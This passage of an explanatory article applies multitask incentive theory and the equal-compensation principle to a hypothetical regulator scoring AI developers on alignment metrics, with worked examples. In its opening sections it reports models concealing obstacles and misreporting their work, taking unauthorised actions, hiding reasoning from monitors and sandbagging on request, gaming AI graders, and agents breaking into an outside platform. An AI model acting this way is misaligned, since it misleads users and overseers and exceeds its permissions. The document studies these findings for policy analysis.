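# Scoring AI developers on several alignment metrics: balanced incentives and the equal-compensation principle

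## How AI developers are scored on alignment, and why scoring moves effort

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. An *alignment metric* is a number meant to show how well a model or its developer meets one alignment goal, such as the share of test tasks in which a model gives a false account of its own work. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and outside organisations run their own tests and rank the companies. A regulator could go further and attach rewards or penalties to the results. This would require care, because the economics of incentive pay shows that rewarding some parts of a job tends to draw effort away from the others.

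### What the metrics count

Many alignment metrics appear in a *system card*, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI (2026) compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, the model works in realistic office software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task can be completed safely. The metric is the share of runs that end in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. Astra's rate was 3.4%, and Sol's was 18.8%.

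These figures depend a lot on the test set-up. When the testers also gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, which is included by default for users, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. The gap between the two models was then 5 percentage points, whereas a regulator who ran the tests without the policy would find a gap of about 15.

Other metrics measure honesty. In the "broken search tool" test, the model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts the final messages that fail to acknowledge this, and Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. The "coding deception" test counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claims to have verified something the model never verified. Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the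 rates do not estimate how often users encounter it. OpenAI also warns that a run without failures on its tests of obeying restrictions does not establish good behaviour in other settings.

A metric can also rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers in the same system card, longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length. On the version for clinicians, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. HealthBench is only partly a safety test, but a regulator who paid developers for points on it without such a correction could be paying them for answers that were longer but no better.

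Scores on different metrics can also move in opposite directions. In November 2026, OpenAI released two successors to GPT-6 Astra, called GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The decline is notable because GPT-6 Astra had done so well two months earlier on the broken search tool test, which measures much the same kind of candour. Scores on most other alignment tests barely changed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers even that bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models advance and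 so takes an unchanged score to mean that alignment has worsened.

GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar split. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But its *monitorability* was lower. Monitorability is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, in this case by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose and hide it, it could escape detection.

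An outside benchmark score can also differ from an outside reviewer's opinion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of a workplace benchmark, four times the previous best of 9.3%. It traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asks permission before acting and does not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports this result but still calls the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it seems very good at producing whatever AI graders rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, based on use and other people's reports, and it concerns conduct that the benchmark may not cover.

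These results show that the choice of metrics affects which models look safe, but they do not show where OpenAI put its staff or computing power. A model may hide its reasoning better because it is more capable in general, and training for one purpose can have side effects on another. The GPT-6.2 omissions therefore do not prove that the company neglected honesty in favour of better-known tests.

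### Who keeps score, and what depends on it

Developers choose and run the tests in their own system cards. Several outside groups also score developers, using quite different methods. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, led in five of six domains, but the panel singled it out for "questionable military engagements". The ranking only compares companies with one another, and Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports the main finding that the industry as a whole fails to combat "existential" threats.

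The Institute's index covers company conduct broadly and relies on expert judgement. The newer Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, is narrower and more mechanical. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the firm's own test checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model, so a developer with a poor score may lose customers but pays no fine.

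Some testers work for governments. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models follow the goals people intend for them. The testers make the model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and observe whether it sabotages safety research. They also check whether it can tell a test from real use. Their case study covered three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so the depth of an outside audit can differ between developers.

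Government tests can already affect when a product reaches the market. In 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models over their hacking abilities. Such delays cost developers revenue. Both requests were about capabilities, however, while alignment metrics mostly measure what a model tends to do.

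The law in force adds duties, mainly procedural ones. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, test their models for dangers that include loss of human control, bring in independent evaluators in many cases and report to the EU's AI Office. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

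California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

Test results matter under these rules. A signatory of the European code, for instance, must set criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, and must hold back a model that fails them. But none of these laws uses a formula to turn alignment scores into rewards or penalties. A developer that runs its tests properly and reports a 19% rate of misaligned outcomes does not face a larger penalty, for that reason alone, than one that reports 3%. A *scorecard* in the strict sense, a set of metrics with a rule that converts them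 into rewards or penalties, is still a proposal. Its likely effects have to be inferred from theory and from comparison with other fields where pay depends on measured results.

### The teacher and the test

The standard theory comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, models a *principal*, who wants work done and sets the pay, and an *agent*, who decides how to spend effort. Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task. With one task, stronger incentives bring more work, and their main drawback is exposing the agent to risk, since results depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, or one task with several aspects.

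Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their students' success. Opponents replied that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in standardised exams and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or improving how students speak and write. They argued that a fixed wage would be better than pay tied only to what tests can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, because under some conditions the best contract includes no incentive pay.

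Even a hardworking, honest teacher may shift time to the tested skills, because hours are limited and an hour spent on those skills now pays more than an hour of open discussion. This movement of effort from valuable but poorly rewarded work to better rewarded work is called *effort diversion*. Cheating is a separate problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a South Carolina teacher who passed test answers to students in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Padding an answer to gain points on HealthBench is closer to cheating than to effort diversion. A scorecard for AI developers would have to deal with both problems, and a cheat-proof test would still not prevent effort diversion.

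The same problem occurs in factories. A worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality. If inspectors ensure quality, the worker may instead wear out the machines. Similarly, a regulator that closes one gap in its measurements may move the damage elsewhere.

### From the classroom to the AI company

In a scorecard for AI, the principal is the *regulator*, who wants safe systems and sets the rewards. The agent is the *developer*, the company that decides where its effort goes. *Effort* means staff time, computing power and management attention, all of which the company can move between tasks. The *weight* of a metric is the reward for one more point on it. The developer's choice depends on the *marginal reward* of each task, which is the gain from one more unit of effort on it. This equals the weight multiplied by the number of points that the extra unit adds.

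Suppose a regulator pays a developer $1 million for each percentage point it cuts from its rate of misaligned workplace outcomes, and the same for each point it cuts from the rate at which its model conceals obstacles. In a month, a team can lower the first rate by two points or the second by half a point. Although the weights are equal, a month on the first task earns $2 million and a month on the second earns $500,000. A developer that maximizes its payment will assign the team to the first task, even if the regulator cares just as much about the second. It has a reason to work on both only when the marginal reward, the payment for one more month of work, is the same for each.

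Applying the theory to AI developers is an inference. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employees and contractors, and the multitask models published so far on AI treat the AI system itself as the agent. A company also differs from a teacher in that its customers, its legal exposure and the convictions of its staff all give it reasons to do safety work that no regulator rewards. Those reasons weaken a scorecard's effect on where effort goes, but they do not eliminate it as long as the same engineers and computers could be assigned to either scored or unscored work.

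The harm from this shift in effort depends on what the scorecard leaves out, and some safety work is much easier to score than other safety work. The table lists kinds of safety work in order, from the easiest to score to the impossible.

| Safety work | What a scorer can count | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | Refusals and answers over a fixed set of prompts | Users find new tricks that the prompts do not include |
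| Keeping a model within its permissions | Unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces | Rates change with the scenarios and with the model's instructions |
| Making a model report honestly on its work | Final messages that omit or misstate what happened | A grader must check each message against the record of the run |
| Preventing sabotage of safety research | Acts of sabotage in a simulated AI company | The model may recognise the test and behave better in it |
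| Keeping a model's reasoning open to monitors | Misbehaviour that monitors miss when testers tell the model to hide it | Success at hiding on request says little about how often a model hides things unasked |
| Looking for dangers that nobody has yet described | Nothing | A test can exist only after someone has found the danger |

The last row is *unmeasured work*, which is safety work whose results don't change any metric on the scorecard. What counts as unmeasured changes over time, often after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives models very hard hacking problems and places an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Before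 the incident, a developer that had worked on this weakness would have had no such score to report.

A regulator who notices effort diversion could add metrics, for example one for concealed obstacles once the omissions in GPT-6.2 have come to light. A longer list might bring effort back to neglected work, or, as with the factory machines, it might move the neglect to whatever is still missing from the list. The regulator could instead keep the list and change the weights, giving more weight to slow and difficult work. To set those weights well, it would need to know how many points a month of effort earns on each task, and the developer knows this far better than the regulator does.

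It could also set a *cap*, a level of a metric above which further points bring no reward. GPT-6 Astra caused no destructive actions in the workplace tests, so its developer has little more to gain there, with or without a cap. On metrics with room left to improve, a cap would remove the reward for improving past it. The developer might then put the freed effort into other safety work or into its next product, depending on what else it is rewarded for.

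## The equal-compensation principle

How a developer responds to extra metrics, new weights or a cap depends on how it divides its effort under a given scorecard. Under the *equal-compensation principle*, an agent divides effort between competing tasks only if one more unit of effort earns the same on each, and a task where it earns less gets no effort. The derivation is short, but following it step by step helps avoid confusing equal reward per unit of effort with equal weights on the scorecard.

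### How a developer divides its effort

Suppose that a scorecard has several metrics and that each responds to a different safety task. The developer puts effort tᵢ into task i, which gives it a score of mᵢ(tᵢ) points on that metric. The regulator pays a weight of wᵢ for each point. The developer also bears a cost C, which depends only on its total effort T, the sum of all the tᵢ. This cost covers salaries and computing power, as well as the income that the same people and machines would have earned on other work. The developer chooses its efforts to maximise

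Σ wᵢmᵢ(tᵢ) − C(T),

which is its reward on all the metrics together, minus the cost.

Because the cost depends only on the total, moving someone from one safety task to another leaves the cost unchanged. Economists call such tasks *perfect substitutes*. Real safety tasks may be imperfect substitutes, or work on one may even make another easier, and in either case the result changes.

Suppose a developer puts some effort into both task 1 and task 2, then moves a little from task 2 to task 1. Its total effort stays the same, and so does its cost. It gains the marginal reward of task 1, w₁m₁′(t₁), where m₁′ is the number of points that one more unit of effort adds, and loses the marginal reward of task 2, w₂m₂′(t₂). If the two marginal rewards differ, the developer can do better by moving effort to the task with the higher one, so the original plan can be optimal only if they are equal.

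The same reasoning settles the total. Let C′(T) be the cost of one more unit of effort. If a task's marginal reward were above C′(T), the developer would add effort to it, and if it were below, the developer would cut back. So every task that gets effort satisfies

wᵢmᵢ′(tᵢ) = C′(T).

For a task that gets no effort, the condition requires only that the first unit of effort would earn no more than C′(T), since the developer cannot cut effort below zero. If it would earn less, the developer puts no effort into the task, even if the task has a positive weight.

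These conditions identify the best plan as long as later units of effort on a task never add more points than earlier ones, and the cost of another unit never falls as total effort grows. Some research doesn't fit this description, such as a project that needs twenty people for a year before it changes any score. A developer can't find out whether such a project is worthwhile by moving a few people onto it, so it has to compare whole plans.

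The derivation treats the company as a single decision-maker that knows the weights and knows roughly how its effort turns into points. In the published models of AI, the decision-maker is the AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not harming the people in the break room. Rewarding only the coffee may make the system worse at avoiding harm. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes AI alignment as a field in which the structure of the performance metric is unusually transparent. That would probably also be true for a company facing a published scorecard, since its managers could read the weights and work out which task earns the most points for the effort.

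### A hundred staff and two metrics

For example, a developer might have 100 safety staff and be scored on two metrics, A and B. It scores m_A = 8√a points with a people on A, and m_B = 4√b points with b people on B. The square roots make returns diminish, so four people on A earn 16 points, but earning 32 takes 16 people. The developer cannot hire, so a + b = 100, and C′(T) becomes the reward that one more person would bring.

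Suppose both metrics have a weight of 1, which means $1 million per point. One more person adds about 4/√a points on A and 2/√b points on B. These are equal when √a is twice √b, or a is four times b, so the developer puts 80 people on A and 20 on B. One more person would then add about 0.45 points on either metric, worth $450,000. The scores are 71.6 and 17.9, and the payment is $89.4 million. An even split would have earned $84.9 million.

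Suppose, however, that the regulator judges a model by multiplying the two scores, so that a model with a zero on either is worthless to the regulator. The product is 1,280 when people are split 80 to 20 between A and B, and it peaks at 1,600 when they are split 50 to 50. The regulator can get the even split by doubling the weight on B. One more person then earns 4/√a on A and 4/√b on B, and these are equal when a and b are both 50.

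Under both scorecards, the developer moves people between metrics until no further move would increase its reward, at which point the marginal rewards are equal. The weights determine the split at which this happens. With equal weights and 50 people on each metric, one more person would earn the developer $570,000 on A but only $280,000 on B, so it would keep moving people to A until it had 80 on A and 20 on B. Equal weights are therefore not the same as equal marginal rewards. A regulator that gives every metric the same weight, perhaps because this looks fair, in effect favours the metrics on which points are easier to earn.

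The developer may also be able to move staff out of safety. If each person could earn the company $500,000 on product work, C′(T) would be 0.5. With equal weights, the developer would keep 64 people on A and 16 on B, and move the other 20 to products. The ratio of A to B would still be four to one.

In these examples the developer always keeps some people on B, because with a square root the first few people on a task add a lot of points. Suppose instead that the metrics are linear, so that each person adds 4 points on A or 1 point on B, however many colleagues are already on the task. With equal weights, each person earns the developer $4 million on A or $1 million on B, so the developer puts all 100 people on A. Doubling the weight on B, which moved 30 people in the square-root case, now moves none, and neither does tripling it. The marginal rewards become equal only when a point on B pays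 four times as much as a point on A.

| Metrics | Weights on A and B | Staff on A and B | Marginal rewards on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8√a and 4√b | 1 and 1 | 80 and 20 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| 8√a and 4√b | 1 and 2 | 50 and 50 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| 4a and b | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| 4a and b | 1 and 4 | Any split | 4 and 4 |

Even when returns diminish, a developer may put no one on a task if the easy gains on it are gone. Suppose the first new person on B would add only a third of a point, while the hundredth person on A still adds 0.4. With equal weights, the developer assigns nobody to B. It moves people there only if B's weight is more than 1.2 times A's.

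Improvement on real metrics probably slows at some point, if only because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the written policy on asking for approval lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes by about 11 percentage points but GPT-6 Astra's, which was already low, by less than half a point. This compares one intervention on two different models, so it is weak evidence of how quickly returns diminish as a company adds staff.

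*Incentives and gender in a multi-task setting* provides some evidence on whether people drop a task that pays nothing extra. Participants divided their time between counting zeros, which paid by the piece, and positioning sliders, which paid a fixed amount as long as they completed at least 10. Under the theory above, they should have stopped at 10 sliders, but they completed 18 on average. The experimenters gave no feedback during the task, and they attribute the surplus to participants taking care not to fall short. When the experimenters added a reward for sliders, the average rose to between 35 and 51, depending on the kind of reward. So without the added reward, participants put little effort into sliders, but still did more than the minimum. A developer unsure where a regulator's minimum standard lies might leave a similar margin.

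### The same condition in Holmstrom and Milgrom

The agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model receives a fixed sum plus a rate αᵢ for each unit of measured performance on task i. The measurements contain random errors, which make the agent's income uncertain, and the agent dislikes uncertainty. With pay of this form, however, the burden of risk depends only on the pay rates and the size of the errors. It is the same however the agent divides its effort, so it drops out of that decision. What remains is the developer's problem, reward minus cost. For an agent who works on every task, the solution is

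αᵢ = Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the cost of a little more effort on task i.

The term mᵢ′ is missing because Holmstrom and Milgrom choose their units so that one unit of effort adds one unit of measured performance. They note in a footnote that the agent's choices can always be redefined this way. For the developer, this means counting work in points instead of people. One more point on metric i takes 1/mᵢ′ people, and each costs C′(T), so the point costs C′(T)/mᵢ′. Setting the weight equal to that cost gives wᵢ = C′(T)/mᵢ′, which is the earlier condition rearranged. In the example with 50 people on each metric, one more point takes about 1.8 people on A and 3.5 on B, the same one-to-two ratio as the weights.

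Holmstrom and Milgrom next consider perfect substitutes, where the cost depends only on t₁ + t₂. The marginal cost of effort is then the same for both tasks, so C₁ = C₂ and therefore α₁ = α₂. They write that "the agent must equate the marginal return to effort in various tasks". The α's are rates of pay per unit of effort. A regulator that mistook them for weights per point and set those weights equal would get the 80 to 20 split.

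Their example of a builder renovating a house shows what happens when the rates differ. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail. If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on speed earn the builder anything, so in the model the builder gives courtesy no attention.

### Two wordings of the principle

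The name "equal compensation principle" goes back to a 1992 textbook by Milgrom and John Roberts, *Economics, Organization and Management*. *Incentive Pay* (MacKie-Mason, 2008), a set of lecture slides on the book's theory, gives a strict version. If the principal cannot monitor the agent's effort on each activity separately, the marginal payoffs must be equal, or "those with lesser marginal payoffs will receive zero effort". One example in the slides is a programmer whose pay depends on how many lines of code they write, and who therefore tends to write bloated programs, document nothing and do little testing.

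The principle is meant for a regulator that sees scores but cannot reliably monitor who works on what. If the regulator could count the people on each task, it could require 50 on each and would not need the weights to produce that split.

Boyer (2011) words the principle more mildly in *The Twelve Principles of Incentive Pay*, saying that the activity with the lower return gets "too little time or attention". Boyer's equations imply the strict version, because each unit of effort on a task earns a constant rate, as with the linear metrics above. But "too little" better describes the square-root case, where B keeps 20 people and the regulator would have preferred 50.

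The name also refers to a looser principle, that activities the principal values equally should be equally valuable to the agent. This is advice about what the principal should aim for. The strict version is a condition on the agent's behaviour, and it holds whatever the principal values. Even if a regulator cares a lot about honesty and little about refusals, the developer will divide its staff between them only when one more person on either would earn the developer the same reward.

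The two versions agree at the regulator's preferred split if "valuable" means valuable per unit of effort. At 50 to 50, the regulator that multiplies the scores gains as much from one more person on A as from one more on B, since otherwise it would prefer a different split. Because the value per person is equal, the reward per person should be equal too, as it is with weights of 1 and 2. It would be a mistake to read the loose version as a rule about points, because at that split one more point on B raises the product by 56.6 and one more on A raises it by only 28.3.

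A regulator that adds up the scores, and values a point on A as much as a point on B, should weight the two equally. The 80 to 20 split gives it the highest total, and in the linear case it should be content for everyone to work on A. A lopsided split is a problem only if the regulator needs some of both. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), makes a similar point about a salesperson who can spend time on the quantity sold or on the firm's reputation. The case for matching the two incentives depends on attention to quality being essential, which a simple sum of values cannot express.

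### When every split pays the same

Linear metrics with weights of 1 and 4 meet the strict condition. The equal marginal rewards allow the developer to divide its effort, but here they give it no reason to. Each person earns the developer $4 million on either task, so it receives $400 million whether all 100 people work on A, all work on B, or 50 work on each. The regulator values the product of the two scores, which is 10,000 for the even split and zero for either extreme, so it could pay $400 million and get nothing it values.

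Economists usually deal with this by assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an agent who is indifferent between ways of dividing effort as "willing to follow the principal's preference", and Holmström likewise assumes that an indifferent salesperson chooses whatever is best for the firm. This is plausible for an employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like a certain amount of work for its own sake, so a worker on a fixed wage will put in some effort anyway and has no reason to refuse a manager's suggestion about where to direct it.

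The regulator cannot produce an even split by adding a tiny bonus, although a principal can break a tie that way in many economic models. A slightly higher weight on either A or B sends all 100 people to it. With linear metrics and a fixed price per point, no pair of weights makes the developer strictly prefer an even split to every other split. The regulator would need a rule that rewards balance itself, or it would have to rely on the developer's willingness to follow its wishes.

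An AI company has more reasons than an employee to depart from those wishes. Suppose metric A measures whether a model stays within its permissions, and progress on it also helps sell the model to offices. If each person on A brings in an extra $100,000 of sales, a person is worth $4.1 million to the company on A and $4 million on B, so the company assigns everyone to A. Staff who believe strongly in the work on B might push it toward B instead. Either motive can decide the whole allocation, because the scorecard leaves the company indifferent between the two metrics.

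Diminishing returns make the split much less sensitive to such motives. In the square-root example with weights of 1 and 2, the developer does strictly best with a 50 to 50 split, and the extra $100,000 per person on A shifts the best split only to about 59 to 41. The developer's preference for the even split is still quite weak. Moving ten people from B to A would reduce its payment from $113.1 million to $112.6 million, a loss of half a percent, which a manager with another reason to favour A might well accept.

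### Small errors in the weights

Suppose the regulator sets the weight on B 1% too high. With linear metrics, each person then earns the developer $4.04 million on B and $4 million on A, so the developer moves everyone to B. If the weight is 1% too low, the developer moves everyone to A. In the square-root example, a 1% error moves half a person, and a 10% error moves about five. Even with a split of 45 to 55, the product of the scores is only about half a percent below its maximum.

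Most metrics will lie between these extremes. Suppose that scores rise with staff to the power p, where p is one half for a square root and 1 for a linear metric, and that the correct weights would produce an even split. If the weight on B is too high by a fraction e, the ratio of staff on B to staff on A is (1 + e) to the power 1/(1 − p). As p approaches 1, that exponent grows without limit, so small errors in the weight have larger and larger effects.

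| Power p | Rise in a score when its staff double | Staff on B, weight 1% too high | Staff on B, weight 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 50.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 52 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 73 | Almost 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The danger is therefore greatest for metrics on which each additional point takes a company nearly the same resources as the last. A regulator would want to know whether its metrics are like this before relying on finely balanced weights.

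The developer's goodwill offers some protection against small errors in the weights. With linear metrics and a 1% error, the developer earns $402 million from the even split and $404 million from moving everyone to B. A developer that values good relations with the regulator at more than $2 million would keep the even split. But if the regulator multiplied all its payments by ten, the developer would give up $20 million by doing so. Larger rewards therefore leave less room for error in the weights, unless goodwill grows with them.

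A regulator can also get the weights wrong by misjudging how hard the work is. The ratio of one to four is correct only if a person adds four times as many points on A as on B. If a new testing tool makes work on B 5% more productive, it affects the developer just as a 5% rise in B's weight would, and the regulator may not hear about the tool for some time. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier and so has an incentive to concentrate on that one. They find that the principal can reduce this concentration by keeping the agent unsure which task will pay more, although the agent then bears more risk.

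Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find a related weakness in a model that covers, for example, a manager overseeing several projects. Even the best incentive schemes in their model are generally "fragile", meaning small changes in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. This would be worse for a regulator than the switch between tasks in the linear example, where all 100 people keep working, because the people who left one safety task would not move to another.

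## When safety tasks compete and when they help each other

The strict equal-compensation principle assumes that safety tasks are perfect substitutes. But a specialist in one kind of testing may be slow at another, and a tool built for one task may speed up a second. In these cases, a developer may keep working on a task that is rewarded less, or not at all, and a scorecard diverts less effort than it would if the tasks were perfect substitutes.

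### Substitutes and complements

Let C(t₁, t₂) be the developer's cost of putting effort t₁ into task 1 and t₂ into task 2, and let C₁ be the cost of a little more effort on task 1. The *cross-partial derivative* C₁₂ is the rate at which C₁ changes as effort on task 2 rises. The tasks are *substitutes* if C₁₂ is positive, meaning that work on task 2 raises C₁, and *complements* if C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on task 2 lowers C₁. If C₁₂ is zero, effort on one task doesn't change the cost of more effort on the other.

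A simple cost function covers all three cases:

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂,

where the number γ is C₁₂. When γ is 1, the cost is half the square of total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Suppose the developer earns α₁ for each unit of effort on task 1 and α₂ for each unit on task 2. If it works on both, each reward equals the cost of a little more effort on that task, so α₁ = t₁ + γt₂ and α₂ = t₂ + γt₁. For values of γ between −1 and 1, solving these two equations gives

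t₂ = (α₂ − γα₁)/(1 − γ²).

Effort on task 2 is positive only if α₂ is greater than γα₁. So if γ is 0.9, task 2 gets some effort as long as it pays more than 90% of what task 1 pays. If γ is 0.5, it needs to pay more than half as much, and if γ is zero, any positive reward is enough. If γ is negative, the developer puts some effort into task 2 even without a reward, because doing so makes the paid work on task 1 easier. The two rewards have to be equal only as γ reaches 1.

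C₁₂ describes the developer's cost, not the value of the work to society. The regulator that multiplies two scores gains more from a point on one metric when the other score is high, so the two tasks are complements in value. But if the same 100 people do both, the tasks are still perfect substitutes in cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their general formula for the best rewards contains the cross-partials of the agent's cost but not those of the principal's benefit. Value still determines how much harm a given diversion of effort does.

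### The best reward when one task has no metric

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the teacher whose pupils' basic skills show up in tests while their higher-order thinking does not. For an AI developer, task 1 might be keeping a model within its permissions, which has a metric, and task 2 might be looking for dangers that nobody has yet described. The regulator can reward only task 1. If the developer puts some effort into both, the best reward is

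α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the regulator's gains from one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the developer puts more effort into that task. The developer's risk aversion is r, and the variance of the metric's random error is σ².

The numerator is the regulator's net gain from one more unit of measured work. Nobody pays for task 2, so the developer works on it only until its marginal cost, C₂, reaches zero. One more unit of effort on task 1 raises C₂ by C₁₂. To bring C₂ back to zero, the developer cuts its effort on task 2 by C₁₂/C₂₂. The regulator therefore gains B₁ on the measured task and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ on the unmeasured one. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so effort on task 2 rises and the regulator gains on both.

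The denominator comes from the costs. The extra unit of effort costs the developer C₁, which equals α₁. To induce it, the regulator must also raise the reward by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and a higher reward makes the developer's income depend more on random errors in the metric. The added cost of risk is rσ²α₁ times that rise. At the best reward, the net gain equals the two costs together:

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = α₁ + rσ²α₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).

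Dividing both sides by the formula's denominator gives the formula. The calculation includes the developer's costs because Holmstrom and Milgrom maximise the joint gain of the principal and agent, who can then split it through a fixed payment.

For a numerical example, let the developer's cost be

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂ − 0.3t₂.

Let B₁ and B₂ both be 1 and rσ² be 0.5. Then C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and the formula becomes α₁ = (1 − γ)/[1 + 0.5(1 − γ²)].

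| γ | Relation between the tasks | Best reward | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Unmeasured effort with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Complements | 1.09 | 1.65 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 0 | Independent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Substitutes | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The best reward is three times as high for complements as for substitutes, even though the two tasks are equally valuable and the metric is equally accurate in every row. With complements, the best reward is higher than 1, the value of the measured work itself, because each unit of measured work also leads to half a unit of unmeasured work. With substitutes, even the best reward cuts unmeasured effort almost in half.

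A better metric would not remove this difference. If the metric had no random error, or if the developer didn't mind risk, the best rewards would be 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Not minding risk is perhaps more plausible for a large company than for a teacher.

The term −0.3t₂ represents the developer's own motive to do the unmeasured work, such as its staff's convictions or its concern for its reputation. Without any scorecard, a developer with independent tasks does 0.3 units of this work, the point beyond which doing more would leave it worse off. The 0.3 drops out of the formula because it affects how much unmeasured work the developer does, but not how that work responds to a reward for something else.

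The formula applies only if the developer has this motive. If the motive were zero and γ were 0.5, the developer would do no unmeasured work whatever the regulator paid for task 1. A stronger reward therefore couldn't reduce that work, and the best reward would return to 0.67. In this model, the case for a weak reward depends on the developer already doing useful work that nobody pays for.

A regulator that misjudges γ can do more harm than good. Suppose it believes the tasks are independent and pays 0.67, but γ is actually 0.5. The developer then stops the unmeasured work completely, and the joint gain is 0.333, slightly below the 0.345 with no reward and well below the 0.381 at the best reward. If the tasks are instead complements, with a γ of −0.5, paying 0.67 is still much better than paying nothing. The joint gain is 1.59, compared with 0.66 without a reward and 1.75 at the best reward.

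The best reward for a task can also be zero even when the task is worth doing. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 1.5. The formula gives a reward of 0.18. But the developer already does 0.3 units of unmeasured work, which makes the first unit of measured work cost 0.15, so the reward produces very little effort while still exposing the developer to risk. The joint gain is 0.490 with the reward and 0.495 without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives.

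### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

Researchers can rarely observe C₁₂ directly, but they can check what happens to unrewarded work when the reward for other work goes up. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this with 126 workers in five Chinese firms that made clocks and electronics. The workers did simple tasks, such as packaging alarm devices or fitting parts into clock modules. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not trace defects to individual workers.

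After a baseline period, half the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Each stage usually lasted about a day. Meanwhile, inspectors secretly checked the products and recorded each worker's defects.

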